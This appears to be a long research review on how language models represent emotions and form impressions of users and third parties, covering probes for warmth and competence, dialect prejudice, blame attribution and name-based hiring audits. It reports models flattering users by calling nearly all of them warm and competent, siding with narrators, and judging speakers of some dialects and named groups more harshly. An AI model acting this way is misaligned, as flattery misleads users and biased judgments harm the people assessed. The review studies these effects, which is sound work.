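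A more direct test would use a sentence in which Sam's emotion is irrelevant, such as "Sam's postcode is on the form". If the model attaches a permanent label to Sam, a probe should detect fury at "Sam" even there. If the model instead retrieves the emotion when it is relevant, the probe should detect little or no fury there, but strong fury if the next sentence is a question about whether it is safe to knock on Sam's door. A researcher who probed only the postcode sentence might conclude that the model no longer represented Sam's anger, even though it could still answer questions about it correctly.

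Some emotional information persists without a new mention. In another of the study's prompts, a user says that a ten-year marriage has been going either really well or really badly, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the "happy" reading differed slightly between the two versions through the description of the party, and the difference became large just before the assistant's reply. But this could reflect the mood of the whole passage rather than a label on either partner.

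Retrieval can still produce consistent behaviour, since a model that looks up the same sentence each time will tend to give the same answer. But the model can also make the retrieval errors that occur in long lists, such as finding Dana's calm instead of Sam's fury.

### Why an emotion is not a judgment

Suppose Sam is cheerful after kicking a dog, and Dana is furious about it. A probe for pleasant emotion should score Sam higher than Dana, because cheerfulness is pleasant and fury is not. But most people would judge Sam more harshly, partly because of the cheerfulness. The dog's terror is also unpleasant, but it gives no reason to think badly of the dog.

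The emotion vectors do not separate good people from bad either. When Sofroniew and colleagues divided them into ten groups by similarity, "valiant" fell into the same group as "greedy", "spiteful" and "vindictive", and "remorseful" fell into the same group as "envious". These groupings make some sense for emotions, but they combine words that imply very different opinions of a person. The list also contains words such as "kind", "lazy" and "greedy", which can describe either someone's character or a passing state. A high reading for "lazy" at Sam's name would be ambiguous, because the stories used to build the vector describe how a character feels in one situation, not what the character is usually like.

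Emotion also differs from the sentiment of a text. Khan and colleagues treat recognising emotion and classifying sentiment as related but distinct tasks. In their experiments, probes given the whole activation classified sentiment better than probes given only the emotion scores.

Emotion vectors can nevertheless change how favourably a model treats something. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector to the words describing an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. If two activities were equally popular beforehand, Claude would choose the one with the added vector about 77 percent of the time for "blissful" and 15 percent for "hostile". The same method could test judgments of people. If adding "hostile"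 at Sam's name made the model less likely to hire Sam, the researchers would still have to check whether the vector had lowered the model's evaluation of Sam or only made it represent Sam as angry.

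## Impressions of the person who wrote the prompt

Sam and Dana are people mentioned in a model's input. A chatbot's user, who writes the input, may also come across as rude, kind, clever or confused without describing their own character. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) looked for signs of such impressions in three small open models. They use "impression" as an analogy and do not claim that a model perceives anyone.

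### Warmth and competence

Deas and McKeown based their study on the stereotype content model, a psychological theory that Fiske and colleagues set out in 2002. It describes impressions of people and groups in terms of warmth and competence. Warmth is how friendly and honest their intentions seem, and competence is how able they seem to act on those intentions. People tend to see their own group as high on both dimensions and stereotyped outsiders as low on at least one. When judging individuals, they usually give more weight to warmth.

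Both dimensions are evaluative, but a person can be high on one and low on the other. A skilled burglar is competent and cold, while a well-meaning friend who breaks your computer is warm and incompetent. A single score for good or bad would lose this difference. Some psychologists also split warmth into sociability and morality, and competence into ability and agency. The split between sociability and morality could matter for Sam, who might kick dogs and still be good company.

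Models seem to organise traits in a similar way. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared trait directions in Qwen 2.5-7B with people's ratings of fictional characters. Two components, which correspond to social warmth and intellectual competence, captured much of the variation among the directions.

To get messages with known traits, Deas and McKeown asked each model to write sample messages to a chatbot from a user who was, for example, "friendly and meticulous". They used 131 adjectives for warmth or coldness and 104 for competence or incompetence, both singly and in every pairing across the two lists, in either order, which made 27,483 descriptions. Each model wrote ten messages per description, for a total of 274,830. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked to write as a caring but unintelligent user, it produced a badly misspelled request for help with a laptop.

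Four language-technology researchers then read pairs of messages and chose the one that showed more warmth or more competence. Their choices largely matched the intended traits, so the messages convey those traits to at least these four readers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.75 for warmth and 0.60 for competence.

### What models say and what probes find

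Deas and McKeown gave the messages back to the models and asked, "What is your impression of me?" The models had to choose between "warm" and "cold", or between "competent" and "incompetent". In another version, the models gave their impression of a text's author instead. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the trait behind the message.

| Model | Warmth, "me" | Warmth, "the author" | Competence, "me" | Competence, "the author" |
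|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.7 | 61.5 | 51.8 | 59.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 80.8 | 51.9 | 65.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 47.7 | 74.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |

When the question was about "me", the models flattered the user, answering "warm" at least 96 percent of the time. The two Llama models also answered "competent" at least 98 percent of the time. About 48 percent of the messages came from warm traits, so a model that always answers "warm" will score about 48 percent, whatever information it has about the user. The near-chance scores therefore don't show that the models lacked this information. A better test would check whether the model gives "warm" a lower probability after a rude message than after a kind one.

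The researchers suggest that training models as assistants may bring out the flattery. That training can't be the whole explanation, because versions of the models without it also called nearly every user competent, and two of the three called nearly every user warm.

Probes did better than either kind of question. The best were 80 to 90 percent accurate for warmth and 75 to 85 percent for competence, and accuracy peaked around the middle layers or earlier. The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on many thousands of labelled messages, while the models had to answer without examples. For warmth in Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's lead over the question about the author is less than ten points, and that training might account for it. The difference between the two questions is harder to dismiss, because the same model judging the same messages was 29 points more accurate when it no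 longer had to address the person it was judging.

### Better answers for warm and competent writers

Deas and McKeown then applied their probes to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations with chatbots. The three models answered the messages, and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B rated the answers from 1 to 9. A regression estimated how the ratings varied with the two probes' readings, controlling for the lengths of the message and the answer.

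The last column below gives the regression coefficients as odds ratios. A value of 2 means that the odds of a higher rating double when the probe's estimate goes from certainly cold to certainly warm, or from certainly incompetent to certainly competent.

| Model | Impression | Average rating if low | Average rating if high | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Warmth | 6.08 | 6.52 | 2.9 |
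| Llama-3.2-1B | Competence | 5.81 | 6.32 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Warmth | 7.72 | 7.99 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Competence | 7.70 | 7.78 | 1.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Warmth | 7.37 | 7.81 | 2.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Competence | 7.38 | 7.51 | 1.4 |

All six regression effects are statistically significant. But the differences between the averages are small (0.08 to 0.51 points on a nine-point scale), and only three of them are significant.

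The researchers also counted hedging terms, words that express uncertainty or vagueness. In the regression, answers to a message that reads as certainly competent contain 50 to 69 percent fewer of them than answers to one that reads as certainly incompetent. The simple averages differ in the same direction, but by much less, and the difference was not significant in any of the three models. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, answers to competent-sounding users contained 0.62 hedging terms on average, against 0.72 for the others.

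The two analyses of warmth and hedging contradict each other. In OLMo-2-7B, the regression associates warmth with more hedging, while the averages show significantly less. In Llama-3.2-1B, the regression associates warmth with less hedging, while the averages show more. Competence may well predict hedging, but we can't reliably tell from these data whether warmth does.

The warmth and competence probes do not seem to measure the same overall evaluation. On the real messages, their readings had weak negative correlations, between −0.12 and −0.27. The two probes agreed (both high or both low) on only 28 to 39 percent of messages.

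### Politeness, slang and African American English

The model-written messages contain some obvious clues to the user's warmth and competence. Messages from warm users had more greetings and more polite forms such as "could", while those from cold users had more negations and more uses of "why" and "just". Messages from competent users had more prepositions and articles, and those from incompetent users had more informal language and internet slang. A classifier that only counted words did much better on warmth than on competence, which suggests that word choice conveys much of the warmth. The probes beat this classifier at most layers.

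Deas and McKeown point out that the slang overlaps with features of African American English, which they call African American Language. They ran Llama-3.1-8B's probes on 400 tweets, half in this variety of English and half in the English typical of white Americans. The more strongly a tweet reflected African American English, the lower it scored on warmth (a correlation of −0.32) and competence (−0.52).

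People tweet about different things, so the researchers also used pairs of texts with the same content in both varieties. The African American English versions again read as much less competent and slightly less warm.

The model may form a worse impression of these writers, or the probe may have learned from the model's caricature of an unintelligent user that informal spelling means incompetence, and then applied that rule to tweets. In that case, the caricature would still be evidence of a stereotype, since the model wrote it, but it would not show that the model makes the same judgment when it reads tweets.

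### How models judge speakers of a dialect

Studies of dialect avoid this problem by measuring the model's outputs. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method that sociolinguists have used since 1960, in which listeners hear the same message in different varieties and judge the speakers. The researchers gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, prompts such as "A person who says ... tends to be" and compared the probabilities of various adjectives. They call this matched guise probing, although it doesn't train a classifier on activations.

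GPT-4 associated African Americans with words like "passionate" and "intelligent" when the prompt named the group, but associated speakers of African American English with "suspicious" and "aggressive". Across the models, the associations with the dialect were more negative overall than any human stereotype of African Americans recorded in experiments since the 1930s. The researchers repeated the test with noisy text and with other dialects, including Appalachian English, and concluded that a general bias against errors or dialects could not explain the results.

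The dialect also affected hypothetical verdicts. An earlier version of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports that models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants whose statement was in African American English and 62.1 percent of those who used standard English. When the defendants were guilty of first-degree murder, the models sentenced 27.7 percent of the first group and 22.8 percent of the second to death.

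The same study compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words the models associated with African Americans by name rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For words associated with the dialect, it barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. As with the flattering answers about "me", a model can describe a person or group politely and still have much less favourable associations with them.

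More recent models still judge people by dialect. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on seven dialects. Each model read a passage in dialect and the same passage in standard German, then assigned adjectives to the two writers. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated" on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means that every choice fits the stereotype, even though the passages came from Wikipedia articles. When asked to recommend, for example, which writer should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker, it scored 0.91, which means that just over 95 percent of its choices followed the stereotype.

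Bui and colleagues also replaced the dialect passages with standard German in which about half the words were randomly distorted. For every trait except friendliness, the models showed more bias against real dialect than against this distorted text. Results were mixed for friendliness, the one favourable trait in the stereotype of German dialect speakers. In the adjective task, most of the significant results linked dialect writers with unfriendliness, but in the decision task, models treated them as the friendlier colleagues. Deas and McKeown found a similar pattern, with a strong effect on competence and a weaker or less consistent one on warmth.

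Naming the dialect usually increased the bias further. Hofmann and colleagues found that models' judgments were more favourable when the prompt was explicit, but their prompts named a racial group, whereas Bui and colleagues named a way of speaking. Developers have put much more effort into preventing insults to racial groups. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, likewise found more bias when they labelled tweets as African American English. The bias also grew when models rated two versions of a tweet together instead of separately, though not consistently in every Llama model. A test that shows a model one writer at a time may therefore underestimate the bias in a ranking of job applicants.

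A dialect can also help a writer in one role and count against them in another. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, had ten models assess people as tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige than Pidgin, did better than standard American English when the models assessed tenants, but worse as the relationship became more personal. If the models had stored one overall score for the writer, it should have shifted all three assessments in the same direction. A model wrote the Nigerian versions of the sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

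### Knowing a stereotype and holding it

A model may have learned which group speaks a dialect without learning a negative judgment of that group. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. Straattaal is a variety of Dutch that developed in multicultural cities and uses words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English.

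Seven models assigned Straattaal words and their standard equivalents to one of two names, only one of which was typical of people with a migration background. On the same scale from −1 to 1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen3-30B only 0.05. So the strongest models had clearly learned the stereotype of who speaks Straattaal.

GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were less negative about Straattaal than people were. On a 100-point scale from negative to positive, the 83 human participants rated it 44 points below standard Dutch. The gap was 10 points for GPT-5.1 and a statistically insignificant 6 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Yet both models placed Straattaal about 45 points below standard Dutch in social class, a bigger gap than the human participants gave. Models told to answer as Straattaal speakers rated it more positively than standard Dutch.

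These ratings could be as polite as the answers about "me", and Oldenhof and colleagues doubt that the word test reveals an "implicit" attitude behind them. They gave a version of the test to forty people, who made completely stereotypical choices in 100 of 160 rounds. The participants had apparently noticed the pattern and followed it deliberately. In people, an established reaction-time test of implicit attitudes correlated only weakly with their ratings (0.19). In models, the word test and the ratings correlated at 0.58, which suggests that both draw on the same learned associations.

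### A trait or a style of writing

The most serious problem with the warmth and competence probes is that Deas and McKeown trained them on text a model wrote to display a trait. A probe could succeed by detecting the way the model portrays a cold person's writing. It would then be detecting curt prose, and would classify a kind person writing in a hurry as cold.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, made a similar criticism of earlier research on users' demographics, including *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), which used probes for a user's age, gender, education and social class. When a model writes a conversation for a female user, it fills the text with its own stereotypes of women, and a probe trained on these conversations may learn those stereotypes instead. To avoid this, Neplenbroek and colleagues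 trained their probes on plain statements such as "I am a 16-year-old". This works less well for character, because someone who says they are warm and competent may well not come across as either.

Researchers can also check a probe by testing it on text where style and content conflict. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with probes for the capabilities that a request requires. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes classified the relevant property correctly 79 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for the stronger classifiers that used only the text. To test probes for impressions, a researcher could write an abrupt message from someone trying to save an injured dog and a charming one from someone trying to cheat a relative. If a warmth probe gives the charming message a higher score, it is responding to the writer's manners.

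### What an intervention would have to show

Even a perfect warmth probe would not explain why warm writers get better answers. Polite people may ask clearer questions, or easier ones. Llama-3.1-405B may also have given higher ratings to replies in friendly conversations. With dialect, a model might answer badly because it saw little of the dialect in training and misunderstood the question. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites an estimate that African American English makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in major training datasets.

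Suppose two users ask how to reset a router, one in tidy prose and one with many spelling mistakes, and the model hedges more in its answer to the second. A researcher could keep the misspelled text unchanged and steer its activations along the competence direction until the probe gives the same reading for both messages. If the hedging falls to the level of the tidy version, and the model can still restate the question as accurately as before, the impression probably contributed to the hedging. Steering the tidy message the other way should add hedges. Random changes of the same size should have much less effect. So should steering along a direction for spelling mistakes, since otherwise the "impression" could just be the spelling. A judge rating the quality of the answers should see a neutral version of the question, so that the user's writing style doesn't affect the rating.

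Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, carried out much of this programme for film recommendations. They wrote matched conversations that differed only in whether they contained hints about the user's race, gender or age. How much the hints changed a model's activations predicted how much they changed its recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing the direction of that change while the model wrote its answer reduced the influence of the hints, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. But they could remove the influence of one characteristic without affecting that of another only in some models and for some characteristics. Nobody seems to have done the same for warmth or competence.

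### How people write and what they report

Models form impressions from the subjects a user brings up as well as from style. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that models infer demographics from these subjects. For example, a model may treat a man who asks about clothing design as a woman, even if he has already stated his gender. Steering with the probe's weights moved the model's representation back towards what the user had said. The models also retained stated information over six further rounds of conversation, though not equally well. Probe accuracy stayed above 90 percent in Llama 3.1 8B but fell to 67 percent for age in OLMo 2 7B. Deas and McKeown used only opening messages, so they could not test whether an impression of warmth lasts as long, or whether an apology would repair a bad impression. A chatbot that keeps a profile of its users could preserve an impression for much longer.

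Spontaneous trait transference would be a different effect, in which a model attributes to the writer a trait that the writer describes in someone else. Suppose Dana writes to a chatbot, "My neighbour Sam kicked a dog. Who should I call?" Her message is civil and its purpose is kind, but it describes cruelty. With transference, the model would treat Dana herself as cruel. The dialect studies with matched texts can't detect this because they vary only the style. A test of transference has to vary the meaning while keeping the style constant.

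The researcher could write three messages with wording as similar as possible: "I kicked a dog", "Sam kicked a dog" and "A falling branch hit a dog". A low warmth reading for the first message would reflect a reasonable inference about the writer. If the messages about Sam and the branch lower the reading equally, compared with a message in which Sam walks the dog, the probe is probably responding to an unpleasant subject. If the message about Sam lowers it more, some of Sam's cruelty may have attached to the writer. If the model also gives worse answers when the reading is low, people who report abuse would get worse help because of what they witnessed.

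## Whether a judgment of one person changes the verdict on another

If a model gave Dana worse help because she had described Sam's cruelty, a fact about Sam would have changed how the model treated Dana. Most of the evidence on effects like this comes from stories about two people, in which researchers change something about one person and see whether the model's verdict on the other changes.

### The other party's gender

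On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict they were in, and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. For *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) collected 11,270 posts about a writer and one other person. They kept only posts on which at least 70 percent of readers agreed. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of the two people's genders (male or female), and left the events unchanged. Four models then judged whether the writer was at fault.

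The analysis gives each post its own starting point, because some writers behave much worse than others:

log-odds of blame = b₀ + b₁W + b₂O + b₃WO + u

W is 1 if the writer is a woman, O is 1 if the other party is a woman, and u is the post's tendency to attract blame. For Llama-3.1-70B, b₁ was −0.73 and b₂ was 2.09, so making the writer a woman multiplied the odds of blame by 0.48, and making the other party a woman multiplied them by 8.1. Across the four models, making the writer a woman cut the odds of blame by 9 to 52 percent, and making the other party a woman multiplied them by 2.7 to 9.2. The interaction term b₃ was not significant in any model.

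If a model has a 10 percent chance of blaming a man for how he treated another man, changing the other man to a woman raises that chance to 23 percent with the smallest of these effects and to 51 percent with the largest. But few posts leave the verdict this uncertain. Changing a gender altered only 5 to 19 percent of verdicts, and some of those changes went against women. The net shift in women's favour was 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points.

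In one post, a man refused to move near his partner's university because the degree didn't seem worth the rent and debt. All four models cleared him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. That swap also turns a same-sex couple into a mixed-sex one, so the researchers repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that weren't about romance. The other party's gender still affected the verdict in all four models, but the effect was smaller, multiplying the odds by 2.1 to 4.2.

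The writer's conduct is the same in both versions, so the verdict on the writer changes only because of a fact about the other party. That doesn't mean the model has attached a judgment to the wrong person. The models favour women in these conflicts, and if they mistakenly applied that favour to the writer, writers in conflict with women should get less blame, but they get more.

Moral weighing explains the direction better. Sharma and colleagues also had the models rate the other party on ten-point scales. Women scored 0.42 to 0.50 points higher than men for sympathy and 0.29 to 0.47 points higher for harm suffered. The more these ratings rose, the more likely the verdict was to turn against the writer, and this link was significant in three of the four models. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the models count the same conduct as worse when it hurts a woman. A model can only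 have this bias if it keeps track of who did what to whom.

Grammar may explain part of the gap between the two effects. The writer uses "I", which doesn't show gender, while "he" or "she" marks the other party's gender throughout the post.

### Who tells the story

Gender brings in attitudes from training, so a post that explicitly criticises the other party is a closer match to Sam's case. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, added sentences such as "They've done this kind of thing before" to 2,939 posts from the same forum. Four models changed their verdicts in 10.6 percent of cases. They changed 8.1 percent when the added sentence was irrelevant, such as one about the weather, and about as many when they judged the same text again. The criticism therefore accounts for only two or three percentage points, and some of that is reasonable,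 since a history of bad behaviour is evidence about who started a fight.

What writers say about themselves can also count against them. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts against the writer by 1.9 points. Retelling the post in the third person changed 27.3 percent of verdicts, but the change of narrator probably explains about six points of that, because a first-person version that only dropped the forum's own language and labels changed 21.3 percent.

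Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, asked four chatbots whether the narrator was at fault in 1,000 conflicts, each told once from each side. DeepSeek's model found neither narrator at fault in 82.3 percent of conflicts through its API and in 43 percent through the public chat app.

Each narrator in these pairs complains about the other, so transference would make the model judge the speaker more harshly. But DeepSeek's model usually sided with the speaker, at least when used through the developer interface. Leniency that strong could easily hide a small transference effect.

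### Unpleasant text about nobody in particular

A harsh verdict on Dana might have little to do with Sam, because unpleasant text of any kind can make some models judge more harshly. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested this with 30 short narratives and 30 images, divided equally into positive, neutral and negative. The narratives might describe a picnic (positive) or a foul smell (negative). They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, that might excuse someone's behaviour.

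For verdicts on other people, they used only the narratives, which they placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1 then judged 500 everyday actions and 250 Reddit conflicts.

Negative narratives made Qwen3-4B more likely to call an everyday action wrong, by more than 20 percentage points compared with no narrative and more than 15 compared with neutral narratives. Verdicts on the longer Reddit posts changed less. The largest change was in Gemma, whose probability of blaming everyone involved rose by 7.1 points compared with no narrative and 4.45 compared with a neutral one. GPT-4.1's verdicts did not change significantly in either test.

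The paper's headline result, a shift of over 30 percent, comes from a different task, in which the models chose their own actions. That shift was measured in Llama, whose choices became less moral even after a pleasant narrative.

A foul smell is not an act and is not connected to anyone in the conflict, so the model has no judgment of one person to transfer to another. The rise in verdicts against everyone also looks like the effect of a general mood, since a misplaced judgment should fall on someone in particular. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) supports this interpretation more directly. When it steered Qwen3 towards disgust, the model condemned behaviour in moral vignettes more strongly overall, though it still condemned harmful acts more than harmless ones.

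However, at least one of the narratives includes another person, a roommate who doesn't care about cleanliness. When Qwen3-4B reasoned in writing before choosing an action, it wrote that this experience might have put the user in a bad mood and affected the user's decision. Some of the effect may therefore come from the model's prediction of how a person in that situation would act.

### Prestige, beauty and victims

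In a halo effect, one good quality improves judgments of a person's other qualities. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) found a strong halo effect in three models that read images. Attractiveness made their judgments of a person significantly more favourable in 28 to 33 of 33 trait comparisons. This effect is between traits of the same person, not from one person to another.

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, looked for both kinds of effect in five models, with ten valid runs per version of each case. The results for prestige were mixed. DeepSeek V3.1 sentenced a doctor who stole from patients to 3.14 years on average and a receptionist who did the same to 2.08. In three other models, the gap was about three months or less, and in two of those the receptionist got the longer sentence. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no valid answers. In a discrimination case,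 all five models made a prestigious company pay 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as an ordinary one, compared with about 3 times in the human benchmark. The higher amounts may reflect the company's presumed ability to pay rather than its prestige.

In one of Liu's two tests involving two people, an expert witness from either Yale or Ohio State testified about a defendant's mental fitness, and the models rated the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10. Ratings were 0.1 to 0.6 points higher with the Ohio State expert, compared with 1.5 in the human benchmark. Individual ratings ranged from 3 to 9, so ten runs are too few to establish such small differences. The expected direction is also unclear, because Liu assumes that a more convincing expert would help the defendant, but this expert says that the defendant is fit to stand trial.

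In the other, more useful test, Lucia lends her iPad to Ariana, who either returns it or breaks it. Lucia behaves the same way in both versions, yet the models rated her character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when Ariana broke the iPad. Ratings by people in the benchmark study rose by 0.5 points. Psychologists call this the virtuous victim effect. Ariana's bad deed therefore improves the models' judgment of Lucia. If the models had transferred Ariana's carelessness to Lucia, they would have rated Lucia lower.

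### A speaker who reports a colleague

Lucia is a victim and the Reddit writers are parties to a quarrel, so none of them is in Dana's position. A whistleblower's position is closer to hers. In Wu and Dreher (2026), *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, a physician learns that a colleague is billing for treatments that never happened. The physician either stays silent or tells the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper.

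Speaking up about fraud improved the physician's character rating by 0.62 to 2.61 points on a six-point scale in five models, and by 1.23 points in a human sample. Describing fraud evidently didn't make the physician seem dishonest overall, but reporting it is a good deed and staying silent is arguably a bad one, so credit for speaking up could outweigh any dishonesty transferred from the fraud to the physician.

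The human participants were also more inclined, by 0.66 points, to think that a physician who spoke up wanted to harm the colleague. The models' ratings of this motive changed by between −0.38 and +0.49. The human participants attributed to the physician a motive for telling the story, not the colleague's dishonesty, so even their result is not transference.

Models might represent the physician more harshly than their output shows, as some seem to do with rude users. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tested this in Gemma 4 12B with probes for four motives. They put the probe readings and the model's own ratings on one scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state a motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite.

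When the physician told the hospital, the probe read 0.10 for intent to harm and the model's rating was −0.02. The difference was not statistically significant, so there was no sign of hidden suspicion. Adding a reason for resentment raised the probe reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20, which shows that both measures could detect malice.

For praise, however, the probe read 0.05 on concern for others, while the rating was 0.79. A model's answer can therefore make a speaker look better than the probe reading does, so a study of transference that used only ratings might miss a small negative effect.

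In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude gave low ratings to someone who said that, of a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, the man was more likely to be a doctor. The speaker was rated low for their own remark, so no judgment was transferred from one person to another.

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes systems that flag people who quote hateful words to argue against them. This older problem looks more like blaming people for the words they quote, but such a system may only be misreading the post, without judging its author.

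### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have tested trait transference itself in a language model, with an actor, a speaker who only describes the actor, and a bystander. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) has much of the setup such a test needs. In its simulations, one model agent acts, a second witnesses the act and gossips about it, and the others use the gossip when they next deal with the first agent. The same simulations could show whether agents also become less willing to cooperate with a witness who passes on bad reports.

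In a simpler test, Dana would mention, with Lee in the room, that Sam either kicked a dog or walked one. The model would then judge Dana, Lee and Sam in an unrelated dispute, each in a separate conversation. The table shows how the kick should change its verdicts, compared with the walk.

| What the model does | Sam | Dana | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links the deed only to Sam | Harsher | No change | No change |
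| Becomes harsher in general | Harsher | Harsher | Harsher |
| Transfers the trait to the speaker | Harsher | Harsher | No change |
| Gives credit for reporting | Harsher | More lenient | No change |

Without Lee as a comparison, a general mood would look like transference. Dana and Lee should swap places in half of the texts to rule out an effect of word order. Giving Dana credit for reporting could cancel out transference, so Dana should mention the dog only when asked how Sam spent the afternoon.

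The test would also need a sensitive measure, because transference is fairly weak even in people and models often change their verdicts when given the same text twice. Researchers could record the probability that the model gives to each possible verdict, as Shaw and colleagues did, which would reveal shifts too small to change the verdict.

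## Hiring, lending and medical decisions when only the name changes

Unlike the proposed test with Sam, Dana and Lee, which varies what each person did, a name audit varies only the name. If a model consistently treats two applicants differently, the difference must come from what it learned about names like theirs in training.

Economists developed the method to study employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. They reported in 2004 that applicants with distinctively White names, such as Emily and Greg, got 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) put the gap at about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5 percent, or one lost callback for every 31 applications. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) note in *Linguistic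 Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* that a better résumé helped applicants with White names substantially but brought no comparable gain to those with Black names. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters published a much larger study of about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms. Gao and colleagues put the gap in that study at 1.6 points, after adjusting for employer and occupation.

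Models are easier to audit than employers. A researcher can submit one application under thousands of names, and can also resubmit it under the same name to see whether the answer changes.

### Early audits of models

The audits of 2023 and 2024 gave conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports that Salinas, Haim and Nyarko found that models' advice disadvantaged names associated with women and racial minorities across 42 prompt templates, and that Black women fared worst. An and colleagues found that hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, though the pattern depended on the prompt. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports that Tamkin and colleagues tested 70 kinds of decision and found favouritism towards women and minorities. In a single study, Nghiem and colleagues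 found that models favoured some groups when comparing candidates for a job and penalised some groups when setting salaries one person at a time.

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar split between hiring and pay. They gave 120 résumés to seven models of the 2023 generation, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Overall, the models were 14.46 percent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, yet most of them offered women less pay. The largest gap was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for each dollar it offered men. Across all industries, the gap was under three cents.

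The researchers asked about hiring and pay in separate queries, so the lower pay can't be a side effect of hiring more women. That the models favored women in hiring but not in pay is also evidence against a single good or bad score attached to women's names. The models may instead have learned that women earn less and repeated this when asked for a salary, which doesn't require a negative judgment of the applicant.

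### Fourteen models and one prompt

Gao and colleagues created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 entry-level job postings from the United States, 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White first name and surname and the other had distinctively Black ones. The researchers gave each of fourteen models the role of hiring manager, showed it one applicant at a time, and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

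When both applicants in a pair get the same answer, they contribute nothing to the gap. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant gets a callback, and c the number in which only the Black-named applicant does. For GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, so

gap = (b − c) / n = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212

This is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. McNemar's test then asks whether the split between b and c could be chance. If race made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers should divide about evenly, as coin tosses would. The statistic is

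χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

The 1 is a small correction for the counts being whole numbers. A fair coin would give a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty, and above 10.8 one time in a thousand, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The four pairs for each posting are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings, which gave a 95 percent interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

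No later model significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, and seven of those results remained significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. Four showed no clear gap. The table covers seven of the fourteen models. A minus sign means the model favoured Black names, and the last column is (b + c) / n.

| Model | Gap (points) | Only White name called back | Only Black name called back | Pairs with different answers |
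|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
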